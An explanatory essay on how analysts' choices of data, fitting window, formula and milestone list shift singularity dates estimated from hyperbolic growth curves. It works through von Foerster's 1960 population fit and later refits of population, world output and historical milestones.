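# How Analysts' Choices Change Singularity Dates Estimated from Growth Curves

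## How a growth curve produces a date

An analyst computes a singularity date from a record of a quantity that has grown, such as world population or yearly world output. The analyst fits a formula to the record and extends the formula to the date when its value becomes infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Writers on technology borrowed the word for a moment when machines would improve themselves faster than people could follow, and some have tried to date that moment by fitting curves to lists of historical milestones or to the performance of AI models.

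*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to world population and got late 2026. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fitted one to world economic output and got 2047. Part of the gap between these dates comes from the fact that population and output need not grow alike. Part may come from analyst choices, which are decisions about data, formula or method that another competent analyst could reasonably have made differently. To see where these choices enter, one needs the arithmetic that turns a table of past values into a year. The 1960 article is a good place to learn it because it is only five pages long and includes the fitted numbers, which anyone can check with a pocket calculator.

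### Three laws of growth

Let N be the size of a population and dN/dt the number of people it gains per year. Von Foerster and his two colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, start from births and deaths. Each person adds, on average, some net number of people per year (births less deaths), and they call this number the productivity, a. So

dN/dt = a · N

and everything turns on how a behaves as N grows.

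Suppose first that a stays constant. Growth is then exponential, N = N₁ · e^(a(t − t₁)), where N₁ is the population in some starting year t₁. The population doubles every 0.693/a years, so at 1 percent a year it doubles every 69 years, whether it is a thousand or a billion. An exponential curve grows without limit but is finite on every date. World population seems to have grown roughly this way for a long time. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds near-exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, with the population almost tripling every 2,800 years.

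Suppose instead that growth is logistic, meaning that crowding lowers the productivity so that a = r(1 − N/M), where r is the growth rate of a very small population and M is a ceiling. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. As N nears M, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows to a stop. The yearly gain, r · N · (1 − N/M), peaks when N is half of M, and the date of that peak is the inflection date. Von Foerster and colleagues grant that the logistic curve describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

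They doubted that it describes people. Flies compete for the milk, but people talk to one another, and people who talk can form coalitions. A large enough coalition, on their argument, plays a game against nature as though it were one player, and more members may make it a better player. So they assumed, tentatively, that productivity rises with numbers:

a = a₀ · N^(1/k)

with a₀ and k to come out of the data. This gives hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself climbs with the size already reached.

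Yakovenko writes logistic growth, which levels off at a ceiling, as an exponential term minus a term in N², then changes the minus to a plus. The new curve also starts out nearly exponential, but it goes to infinity at a finite date.

### From the law to the date

Put the rising productivity into the first equation, and write plain a for the constant a₀ from here on:

dN/dt = a · N^(1 + 1/k)

Divide both sides by the power of N on the right:

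N^(−1 − 1/k) · dN/dt = a

The left side is the rate of change of −k · N^(−1/k), as anyone can confirm by differentiating it. So the quantity N^(−1/k) falls by the same amount, a/k, every year. If the population was N₁ in year t₁, then

N^(−1/k) = N₁^(−1/k) − (a/k) · (t − t₁)

This is a straight line sloping downwards, and a straight line sloping downwards reaches zero. It does so at

t₀ = t₁ + (k/a) · N₁^(−1/k)

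Every quantity on the right is finite and positive, so t₀ is a definite year after t₁. When N^(−1/k) reaches zero, N itself has gone to infinity. Measuring time backwards from t₀ tidies the line to N^(−1/k) = (a/k) · (t₀ − t), and raising both sides to the power −k gives the formula that the 1960 authors fitted:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a)^k

With k = 1, the falling line is 1/N. Yakovenko recommends plotting 1/N against time, because readers can then follow a straight line down to the time axis and read off the year.

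The line falls to zero for any positive k and any positive a, so an analyst who adopts this law and finds any feedback, however weak, will get a finite date. The data determine only when that date falls, because the formula already ensures that there is one.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the same hyperbola in a different way. It starts from a more general growth equation and simplifies it by assuming that the feedback strength multiplied by the population is much smaller than 1. The simplified equation goes to infinity at a finite time. But the population becomes too large for the assumption to hold before then, so the simplification is no longer valid at the time when the equation goes to infinity.

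### The 1960 fit

Von Foerster and colleagues searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population, ranging from the time of Christ to 1958. They used encyclopedias, almanacs, United Nations and League of Nations publications and a few scholarly books, and discarded figures they suspected had been copied from one another. They say in a note that they left the year 1958 out of their calculations.

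To fit the formula they used least squares, which works like this. Pick trial values for t₀, K and k. Compute what the curve gives for each year that has an estimate, take the gap between curve and estimate, square the gaps and add them up. Then adjust the trial values until the sum is as small as it will go. Squaring stops misses above the curve from cancelling misses below it, and it makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. (Whether one measures the gaps in people or in percent makes a difference, and is itself a choice.) Their results were

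- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

with a typical miss, the root mean square deviation, of about 7 percent. The fraction .87 of a year lands in the middle of November, which let the authors name Friday the 13th in their title. Yakovenko points out that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday.

In 1958, the time left was 2026.87 − 1958 = 68.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99, this is 66.0, and dividing K by 66.0 gives a population of 2.71 billion. The same calculation gives 2.79 billion for 1960. *Human Population* (2018), a university lecture, gives that year as the date world population reached 3 billion, so the curve's estimate is about 7 percent low, which is no more than its typical error.

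The formula also determines the growth rate. Dividing dN/dt by N gives k/(t₀ − t), so with k = 0.99, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. That rate was 0.05 percent at the time of Christ and 1.44 percent in 1958. The population doubles when the time left shrinks to 2^(−1/k), or 0.4965, of its earlier value, so each doubling uses up 50.35 percent of the remaining time. The article gives this fraction as 0.445, but its own formula gives 0.503.

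Starting from the year 0, the fitted curve doubles like this:

| Year on the curve | Population (billions) | Years left | Years to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 2,027 | 1,021 |
| 1021 | 0.19 | 1,006 | 507 |
| 1527 | 0.38 | 500 | 252 |
| 1779 | 0.76 | 248 | 125 |
| 1904 | 1.5 | 123 | 62 |
| 1966 | 3.0 | 61 | 31 |
| 1997 | 6.1 | 30 | 15 |
| 2012 | 12.2 | 15 | 7.6 |

The last column also shows why t₀ is finite. The doublings never end, but each takes about half as long as the one before, so 1,021 + 507 + 252 + 125 and so on adds up to 2,027 years. The share of the remaining time that each doubling takes depends on k. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a hyperbola with k = 2 to world economic output between the years 1 and 1973, and on that curve each doubling takes only 29 percent of the time left before t₀.

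The three authors may not have meant the date literally. Their subtitle says the number of people becomes infinite only if growth keeps to the pattern of the previous two thousand years, and most of their closing discussion is about how to prevent this through a social control on births, which they call a "peoplo-stat". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, therefore reads the date as tongue-in-cheek, and remarked a week before it arrived that the human population was obviously nowhere near a singularity. This is a fair defence of the three, but later writers have used the same arithmetic more seriously.

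### Infinity, inflection and threshold

A fitted curve can yield three sorts of date, and people have called all of them singularities. The first is the date at which a hyperbolic curve goes to infinity. The second is the inflection point of a logistic curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The third is the date at which any growing curve crosses a threshold, such as the year population passes 10 billion or a machine's score passes a human's. If the curve has a ceiling, the threshold must lie below it.

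The differences between these dates are easiest to see when each law starts from the same values. The 1960 fit gives a population of 2.71 billion in 1958, growing at 1.44 percent a year. Three analysts could agree on both numbers and disagree only about the law. The third would also need a ceiling, set here at 15 billion.

| Law followed from 1958 | Passes 10 billion | Passes 100 billion | Inflection | Infinity |
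|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2049 | 2209 | none | never |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.99) | 2008 | 2025 | none | late 2026 |
| Logistic, ceiling 15 billion | 2084 | never | 2044 | never |

All three curves have the same value and slope in 1958, so an analyst can't choose between them from that year's figures alone. An analyst with a longer record, as von Foerster and colleagues had, can distinguish them, but can still choose only among laws that someone has thought to try. The logistic row also depends on a guess about the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling from 15 to 10 billion moves the inflection from 2044 to 2008.

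Raising the threshold from 10 to 100 billion delays the date by another 160 years on the exponential, but by only 17 on the hyperbola. Raising it again to a trillion delays the hyperbola's date by less than two years, because the hyperbola passes all high thresholds shortly before t₀. Roodman's curve for world output similarly passes $500 trillion a year (in 1990 dollars) in 2037, ten years before it goes to infinity in 2047. An analyst who wants to avoid predicting infinity can therefore use a large but finite threshold and report nearly the same year, but that year still depends on the hyperbola.

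### What the margin of error covers

The 24 estimates scatter around the fitted curve by about 7 percent. If some of them had been slightly higher or lower, least squares would have returned a slightly different t₀. The margin in "2026.87 ± 5.50 years", if it is an ordinary standard error as its form suggests, measures how much t₀ would vary with such changes in the scatter, assuming the same formula, choice of estimates and fitting method. It therefore doesn't cover all the uncertainty about when something will happen.

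The margin of error also depends on the errors in the population estimates being independent of one another. If t₀ is moved to 2050 and k is set to 1.08 instead of 0.99, the new curve matches the old one in the year 0 and again in 1958, and the two differ by no more than about 11 percent in between, because the later date and the larger exponent nearly cancel. The published fit appears to rule out 2050 firmly, since that year is more than four margins away from 2026.87, but it can do so only by averaging over two dozen errors that it treats as separate. Estimates for distant centuries tend to share errors, because many reference works repeat one scholar's guess about Rome or Han China. Von Foerster and colleagues removed copied estimates for this reason, but they could not remove errors shared by the estimates that remained.

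Other analysts have found the same trade-off between date and exponent. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette, using data up to 2000, tried t₀ at 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. He considers all three close enough to 1, given the scatter, to be consistent with a simple hyperbola, though his own refit favours 2030. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the parameters, suggests 2100 with k = 1.17 as another reasonably nice fit. That fit was judged by eye and deserves little weight as an estimate, but it shows that a curve with a much later date can still look like a good fit.

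The ± does not include the uncertainty from choosing the curve, the set of estimates or the way of counting the misses. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) measured how large this second kind of uncertainty can be. They gave 164 research teams the same 17 years of trading data from a European futures market and the same six hypotheses to test. The first hypothesis was that market efficiency had not changed over time, and each team had to choose a measure of efficiency and estimate its average yearly change. The median answer was −1.1 percent a year. The middle half of the answers spanned 6.7 percentage points, whereas the median team's own standard error would imply a span of only 3.4. Because the data were identical, the extra spread came from the teams' decisions about how to define efficiency, how often to sample prices and what to discard as an outlier. The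 answers were closer together for hypotheses that left fewer decisions open, such as the one about the trend in a market share.

The finance experiment doesn't justify doubling the ±5.50. Fitting a three-parameter curve to 24 numbers leaves fewer decisions open than defining market efficiency, but those decisions, especially the choice of formula, may matter more. In both cases, a standard error describes the uncertainty within one analysis and can't show how much results vary across reasonable analyses. Roodman's 2047 is the median year of explosion under his fitted model, and the 95 percent range of ±16 years describes how precisely he could estimate that median. He also simulated 10,000 possible paths for world output, including random shocks and imprecise parameters, but explains in a footnote that these simulations leave out uncertainty about the correct structure of the model.

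The 1960 article has a better argument for trusting its curve, which is that the curve extends only 4 percent beyond the last observation. That figure is correct when measured in years, but over those years the curve rises from 2.7 billion people to infinity. The authors also ran the formula backward for fun and found that the population falls to a single person about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then estimated the universe to be about 24 billion years old. They sensibly concluded that the assumption of people communicating with one another loses its meaning in the remote past. A reader may similarly doubt that the formula's assumptions hold as the population approaches infinity.

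Before von Foerster and colleagues had a date, then, they had settled at least the following, and another analyst could have settled each of them differently:

- What to measure. They took the number of people; Roodman took economic output.
- Which values to keep. They began at the time of Christ, dropped suspected copies and left 1958 out of the calculation.
- How to count a miss, in people or in percent, and on what scale to lay out time.
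- Which formula to fit, and which of its parameters to leave free. They let k vary, where they might have fixed it at 1.
- What to call the answer. They called t₀ "doomsday".

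## Where the data begin and end

The fitting window is the span from the first data point in a fit to the last. Von Foerster and colleagues chose a window from the time of Christ to the late 1950s. They could not have ended it much later, but they could have begun it in 1650 or in 10,000 BCE. An analyst today can end it in 1960, 2000 or 2020. Fitting the same formula to these different windows gives singularity dates that are decades and sometimes centuries apart.

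### A date from two figures

With k fixed at 1, the hyperbola is N = C/(t₀ − t). It has only two constants, C and t₀, so two population figures determine it completely. If N₁ people were alive in year t₁ and N₂ in year t₂, then population times years left must equal C in both years:

N₁ · (t₀ − t₁) = N₂ · (t₀ − t₂)

Solving for t₀ gives

t₀ = (N₂ · t₂ − N₁ · t₁) / (N₂ − N₁)

*End of the Population Explosion?* (1997), an article in Discover magazine, puts world population at 1.13 billion in 1850 and 2.5 billion in 1950. Multiplying each population in billions by its year gives 2,090.5 and 4,875. Dividing the difference between these products, 2,784.5, by the difference between the populations, 1.37, gives 2032. That is within six years of the 1960 result, which used two dozen estimates and three free parameters.

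The same formula is easier to interpret when rearranged:

t₀ = t₂ + N₁ · (t₂ − t₁) / (N₂ − N₁)

The estimated time from the end of the window to the singularity is the population at the start of the window divided by the average yearly gain. The world had 1,130 million people in 1850 and gained an average of 13.7 million a year between 1850 and 1950, so the estimated time left in 1950 was 82 years.

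Other date ranges require other population figures. Discover gives half a billion people for 1650. Hilotin's *Population bomb* gives 3 billion for 1960 and 6 billion for 2000. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) uses 7.79 billion for 2020.

| Window | Population at start and end (billions) | Singularity date | Years left at end of window |
|---|---|---|---|
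| 1650–1850 | 0.5 and 1.13 | 2009 | 159 |
| 1850–1950 | 1.13 and 2.5 | 2032 | 82 |
| 1960–2000 | 3.0 and 6.0 | 2040 | 40 |
| 2000–2020 | 6.0 and 7.79 | 2087 | 67 |

If population had followed one hyperbola throughout, every row would show the same date. The first three dates are fairly close together, but the fourth is well after them. Between the last two windows, the starting population doubled while the yearly gain rose only from 75 to 90 million, so the estimated date moved later by more years than separate the windows.

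Some of the scatter comes from errors in the figures. If the 1650 population was really 10 percent higher, the first row changes from 2009 to 2040. For a true hyperbola, a small percentage error in either figure shifts the date by that percentage of

T₁ · T₂ / (T₁ − T₂)

where T₁ and T₂ are the years left at the start and end of the window. For 2000–2020 this comes to about 290 years, so an error of 1 percent shifts the date by three years. When the window reaches a very long way back, the expression shrinks towards T₂, the years left at the end. This is a good reason for starting with the time of Christ. But a long window helps only if one law held throughout it, and if the early figures aren't so much worse than the late ones that they cancel the advantage.

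### Charlemagne, Elizabeth and Napoleon

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that one law did hold throughout, and they supported this with hindcasts, which are forecasts made with data only up to some past date and then compared with what followed. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using their formula and the evidence available in that ruler's day. They put their own accuracy at about 10 years. Bellina and colleagues take these figures to mean that Charlemagne would have expected the singularity 300 years after his own time and Napoleon 30 years after his, but the 1960 article gives them as errors in the predicted date.

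The errors shrink, but so does the time over which each ruler would have had to extrapolate. Counting from 800 for Charlemagne, 1600 for Elizabeth and 1810 for Napoleon, the time left until late 2026 was about 1,227, 427 and 217 years, and the errors are 24, 26 and 14 percent of it. For the authors, who had 67 years to go, the error is 15 percent. Most of the tenfold improvement from Charlemagne to Napoleon comes from Napoleon being nearer to the date. We would expect this from the expression above, because with a long window a given percentage error in the population figures shifts the date by roughly the same percentage of the time left.

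The convergence of the hindcasts on a fixed date is still evidence against steady exponential growth. If population had grown exponentially at 1 percent a year, applying the two-point formula to figures a century apart would always give a date about 58 years after the later figure, whether that figure was for 800 or 1800. The estimated date would keep moving later as newer figures were used. The convergence is weaker evidence for the hyperbola, because other kinds of accelerating growth, such as a series of exponential eras, each faster than the last, can produce something similar. The target date was also the authors' own fit to the full record, so the hindcasts show only that shorter records agreed with the full one.

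Newer data do not reproduce that agreement. Yakovenko fitted the record from 10,000 BCE to 1700, which is about a century more than Elizabeth could have had, and got a singularity in 3130. His formula is

N = N_B / (e^((t_B − t)/T) − 1)

where t_B is the singularity date, T is a growth time of 2,800 years and N_B is 0.39 billion people. This is his logistic equation with the minus changed to a plus, and its curve comes close to a simple hyperbola only once the time left is much shorter than T. So part of the distance between 3130 and 2026 comes from the formula. But the two-point formula shows that the start of the window and the quality of the early figures could account for most of it.

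If every window ends in 1693, when Yakovenko has 580 million people alive, a simple hyperbola starting from his 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE goes to infinity in 1784. Starting instead from the year 0, where his fitted curve gives about 190 million people, moves the date to 2515. The 1960 curve gives only 95 million for that year, which moves the date to 2025. The last two calculations differ only in the population assumed for the year 0, when the Roman and Han empires took censuses but hardly anyone else did. Whether Elizabeth's advisers could have predicted 2026 therefore depends on a figure that modern scholars can't settle to within a factor of two.

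Yakovenko concludes instead that population growth began to follow a different law. From 1700 to 2000 his formula fits well with T cut to 593 years and a singularity in 2030, and at a given population the yearly gain is about four times that on the older curve. He attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels, citing a straight-line relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide over those three centuries. Two quantities that both rise steeply over the same period often have such a relation, so it doesn't show which drove which. The evidence for the break itself is stronger, since the older curve would put today's population at 0.8 billion. If he is right, a data window that starts at the time of Christ combines two different processes, and the 1960 date is so near mostly because of the last 250 years of data.

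### What happened after 1960

The formula predicted world population well for three decades. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in the journal Science: James Serrin's 1975 note, *Is Doomsday on Target?*, and Umpleby's own from 1987, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Population was ahead of schedule in 1987, when the formula gives 4.7 billion people and the world passed 5 billion. Fowler's *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983) treated growth in proportion to the square of the population, which is the k = 1 hyperbola, as already demonstrated by the data.

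The table compares the 1960 formula with later population figures. The 1977 figure comes from Keyfitz (1977), who wrote in March of that year, in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, that the population was passing 4 billion. The 2023 figure comes from the World Bank data that Yakovenko used.

| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
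| 1997 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

For 1990 the formula gives 5.0 billion, when the true number was about 5.3 billion, so the lines crossed a few years later. The historian Alan MacEachern dates the crossing to around 1993, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), and IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) gives the same date. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. The disagreement is trivial, because the formula was then rising by about 170 million people a year and the real population by about half that, so a 1 percent difference between two population estimates moves the crossing by about eight months.

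The law failed much earlier than the crossing suggests. It requires the percentage growth rate to rise with population, from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 2.7 percent in 1990 and 14 percent in 2020. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom UA.News also cites, places the peak of the actual growth rate in the early 1960s. By the table's figures, population grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1977 and 1997, compared with the 2.5 percent required by the formula. Population nevertheless stayed above the curve until the 1990s because it had started higher, at 3.0 billion in 1960 against the formula's 2.8 billion. Comparing totals in 1987 would therefore have strongly supported the forecast, even though comparing growth rates would have shown that the feedback had stopped working.

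The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, if growth since 2023 continued at the 75 million a year that Bellina and colleagues report for 2020 to 2023. For the day before, the formula gave roughly 60 trillion. UA.News wrongly calls the failed model exponential. An exponential curve would have come much closer. Starting from the population and growth rate that the 1960 fit gives for 1958, it reaches 7.3 billion in November 2026, only 12 percent too low. That is partly luck, since actual growth was faster than the exponential at first and slower later. Even so, the forecast failed because it assumed a rising growth rate, which was the new idea in the 1960 article.

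Still, according to MacEachern, the authors' curve beat most demographers' forecasts during the 1970s and 1980s. Fertility also fell, as they had hoped, and UA.News puts the global rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level.

### Refits that include the slowdown

An analyst who extends the window to the present has to decide how to treat the decades in which the hyperbola failed. Bellina and colleagues kept the simple hyperbola and fitted it to population estimates from 1000 to 2020. They required the curve to pass exactly through 7.79 billion in 2020, so the fit determined only the slope of 1/N. The resulting singularity date was 2084 ± 0.6 years.

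That margin is far too narrow. The slope's stated uncertainty of 3 percent corresponds to about two years, and the curve's poor fit is a larger problem. With the published constants, the curve gives 2.1 billion people for 1850, nearly twice the 1.13 billion in Discover. A hyperbola through both the 1850 and the 2020 figures would become infinite in 2049. One that matched the 2020 population and the actual yearly gain of 75 million would do so in about 2124, because 7.79 billion divided by 75 million is 104 years. No single hyperbola can match the nineteenth century, the present total and the present growth rate, so the date depends on which of these the analyst chooses not to match. Bellina and colleagues warn that the choice of the last observation can change the date substantially, and they consider a reliable estimate almost impossible.

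Yakovenko instead changed the formula near the end. On his plot of 1/N, the points from 1700 to 2000 run down a nearly straight line towards zero in 2030, and after 2000 they bend upwards. He replaced the line with

1/N = √((t_s − t)² + τ²) / C

where t_s is 2030 and τ is a cutoff time of 32 years. Far from 2030 the τ term hardly matters and the hyperbola returns. Close to 2030 it keeps 1/N above zero, so that population reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion in that year and then falls, to 5.82 billion by 2062. The date has survived, but it now marks a peak. The longer window also explains why he prefers 2030 to the 2040 and 2050 that Johansen and Sornette tried: with those later dates, no value of τ matches the points after 2000.

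Recent population figures already cast doubt on this forecast. Population was 8.06 billion in 2023, and at 75 million more people a year it would have passed the predicted maximum in late 2025, five years before the predicted peak. United Nations demographers, whom Yakovenko cites, expect the peak in the mid-2080s. He allows that it might come a decade or two after 2030 and says that this would not alter his main findings. A later peak may not alter the break around 1700 or the slowdown after 2000, which are visible in the data, but it would alter the date, which he got by assuming that population would fall after 2030 along a mirror image of its rise.

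### World output and the early centuries

Output can keep growing hyperbolically after population stops doing so, because income per head can also rise. The standard economic argument for expecting hyperbolic growth comes from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993). Kremer assumes that each person has some small chance of inventing something useful and that everyone can use an invention once it exists, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. He also assumes, following Malthus, that population expands to whatever number the technology can feed. The growth rate of population is then proportional to its size, which is the law with k = 1.

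Kremer compared population growth rates with population levels from one million BCE to 1990 and found that they rose together for most of that time, until growth slowed in recent decades. He also tested his argument by comparing separate regions instead of using world totals. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and smaller islands from the Old World and from one another. If his argument is right, regions with more people should have progressed faster in isolation, and by about 1500 the regions ranked in roughly that order in both technology and population density.

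Singularity dates estimated from economic output depend on when the data end, much as those estimated from population do. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* used data that end in 1973, and Bellina and colleagues give 2005 as the singularity date from that line of work. Their own fit uses data from 700 to 2018. With 45 more years of data, it puts the singularity 43 years later, in 2048.

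The 2048 result is weak support for Roodman's 2047. The article gives the 2018 value as 3.4 million, in billions of dollars, which would be about thirty times world output. Adding up income per head for 169 countries, at about $20,000 each, gives about 3.4 million in plain dollars, so the series may have the wrong unit and may not measure output at all. The curve also grows too fast at its end. With k = 2, the growth rate is 2 divided by the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. With 27.7 years left, that is 7.2 percent, whereas the article puts actual growth at about 3 percent. A curve that matched 3 percent in 2020 would reach infinity 67 years later, in about 2087.

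Roodman's model treats growth as partly random instead of requiring output to follow one smooth curve, so a plague or a burst of invention can push output off course for centuries without refuting the model. When he fitted it to output since 10,000 BCE, most past values fell near the middle of the ranges it predicted. In hindcasts, a harder test in which the model predicts each value from earlier data alone, growth was faster than predicted during the Industrial Revolution and slower than predicted in recent decades. The recent miss matters more for the singularity date, because a forecast of 2047 requires growth to speed up soon.

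Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objected that figures for the early centuries are too unreliable to support this kind of fit. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE or 500 CE, so scholars reconstruct it by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at income per head, and any error in the population figure carries over to output. If one discounts those figures, most of the evidence for acceleration comes from the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. A single jump in the growth rate, which implies no singularity, would explain that evidence about as well as a feedback that has operated for twelve thousand years.

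Defenders of the fits can answer that only very large errors in the early figures could hide the acceleration. In the data Yakovenko used, population grew by an average of 0.04 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1693. From 1650 to 1950 it grew by 0.54 percent a year. Tripling the estimate for 10,000 BCE lowers the first rate only to 0.03 percent. Defenders can add that evidence from Kremer's isolated regions supports the same conclusion without any estimate of the world total. They can also argue that in a model like Roodman's, an industrial revolution is a lucky event that a growing economy should eventually experience.

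The first reply shows that growth was much slower before 1700 than after, which Garfinkel can accept. It doesn't show that growth accelerated steadily within those early millennia, as hyperbolic growth requires. The evidence from isolated regions is more relevant, but it comes from a handful of places that also differed in land area, crops and animals. Although it bears on whether larger populations invent more, it doesn't determine how strong the feedback is. Errors in the early data affect the singularity date much more than the general finding that growth accelerated. Doubling the population figure for the time of Christ barely changes the average growth rate since 10,000 BCE, but it moves the singularity from 2025 to 2515 in the calculation that ends in 1693.

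## Which events are counted as milestones

Historical change, unlike population, has no agreed unit, so analysts who want a growth curve for it use a milestone series, which is a list of major events in cosmic, biological or human history. They treat the shrinking intervals between the events as a measure of acceleration.

Analysts turn a list of milestones into a curve by dividing 1 by the number of years between each milestone and the next. If the steam engine came 125 years before modern physics, the rate was 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year. If modern physics came 50 years before nuclear energy, the rate had risen to 0.02. These rates climb over time much as world population did, and the same formulas fit them. But adding one event between the steam engine and modern physics would at least double the rate for part of that interval, so the curve depends on which events the analyst judges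 to be milestones.

### From 302 dates to 28 milestones

The most widely used list comes from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. He first compiled 20 milestones in a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice might be biased. He responded in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) by pooling 13 lists containing 302 dates. The 13 lists included Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and one supplied by the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer.

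Pooling reduces the influence of any one compiler, as long as the compilers do not share a bias and enough of them cover each period. Too few cover the twentieth century. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's includes it, with one entry for the whole century. Modis added his own list partly to fill this gap, and each milestone from the last hundred years is based on a single entry. These milestones have the most effect on the estimated singularity date.

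He then sorted the dates into time bins that are wider for earlier periods, choosing the widths so that each bin contained one cluster of dates. He used the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone. The 28 milestones run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates together to 1995.

Merging treats a cluster of events as one event, even when they are far apart in time. The milestone at 430 million years ago combines the Cambrian explosion with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which Sagan spreads over some 240 million years. Modis himself remarks that major events came at a roughly constant pace between about 800 and 20 million years ago, and he names eleven of them. In the canonical list, the milestones in this period are at 430, 210, 139, 55 and 28.5 million years ago, so the intervals are 220, 71, 84 and 26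 million years, and events that were roughly evenly spaced seem to accelerate.

Some of the acceleration also follows from the length of the list. To get from 15.5 billion years ago to 5 years ago in 27 steps, the time before 2000 has to shrink by an average factor of 2.2 per step. Modis's fit gave a factor of 2.1. The average therefore depends on how many milestones he kept. The dates could in principle be used to test whether the intervals shrink steadily, but bins that widen steadily and hold one milestone each tend to produce that pattern.

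The last step gives each milestone a size. Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones have the same importance I, the added complexity is

ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔT is the interval that follows. With I set to 1, the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor (1950) adds 1/45, or 0.022, because the Internet followed 45 years later. The industrial revolution (1775) adds 1/125, or 0.008. Nothing about transistors or steam engines enters this calculation except their dates. "Complexity" here is another name for the rate at which milestones arrive.

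The equal-importance assumption affects the result. If the 1950 cluster mattered half as much as the industrial revolution, its complexity would drop from 0.022 to 0.011. Modis defends the assumption by saying that he keeps only the most important events, whose average importance is high with relatively little spread around it. But the largest members of a group often differ from each other more than ordinary members do, as with cities or fortunes. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) adds that the milestones were all transformative enough to be broadly comparable, and calls the method a heuristic indicator. That description is reasonable, but a heuristic indicator is a weak basis for forecasting particular years.

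### Singularity dates from the lists

Suppose that each interval is shorter than the one before by a constant factor α. If the present interval lasts ΔT years, all the intervals from now on add up to

ΔT · (1 + 1/α + 1/α² + …) = ΔT · α/(α − 1)

which is finite, for the same reason that the ever-shorter doublings of von Foerster's population curve add up to a finite time. Infinitely many milestones then arrive before a definite date t*. The rate at any milestone is α/(α − 1) divided by the years left until t*, so it follows a hyperbola. Growth that is exponential when one counts by milestones is hyperbolic when one counts by years.

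Modis fitted such an exponential to his list, and it puts the next milestones 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years apart. All the intervals, including later ones, add up to about 25 years, so the series ends in 2020 if counted from his last milestone in 1995. Modis counted from 2000 and wrote that people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that can ever take place. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he wrote that the exponential pattern requires more milestones in 2025 than in the entire twentieth century. He gave both as reasons to reject the exponential.

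The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same list, without the Big Bang, to argue for the opposite view in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected the singularity in 2045 but did not obtain that year by fitting a curve to the milestones. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did fit one. Let y be the number of milestones per year and x the number of years left until the singularity. The best fit was

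y = 2.054 / x^1.003

with a singularity date of 2029 and an R² of 0.9989. (R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, and it is easily high when the rates span eight powers of ten.)

Korotayev gives no margin of error for his singularity date of 2029. Repeating his regression on the dates he lists reproduces that result to within a year or so. The intervals typically differ from the fitted curve by about 20 percent, and that scatter gives the singularity date a standard error of roughly 17 years, slightly more than the gap between 2029 and Kurzweil's 2045.

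Recent milestones account for nearly all of this uncertainty. Moving the origin of life by half a billion years changes the date by less than one year, because singularities in 2029 and 2079 are almost equally far from the first cells. Adding artificial intelligence as a 2023 milestone, as Modis later did, moves the date to about 2051.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled another list, with 20 "biospheric revolutions" from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He used the formula

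t_n = t* − T/αⁿ

in which t_n is the date of event number n and T is the length of the whole record, about 4 billion years. The time left until t* thus shrinks by the factor α from each event to the next. Panov found α = 2.67 and a singularity date of 2004. Korotayev fitted the same list with the kind of curve he had used for Modis's and got 2027.

Panov and Korotayev used different data points. Panov fitted the dates of the events to their positions in the list, so the 1991 event is itself a point, 13 years before a singularity in 2004. Korotayev fitted rates, which he calculated from the intervals between events. He used 1991 only as the end of the interval that began in 1950, so the latest point on his curve is 1950. Panov's method is also more sensitive to the number of events. An extra event in the age of the dinosaurs would renumber every later event in his formula but would split only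 one interval in Korotayev's.

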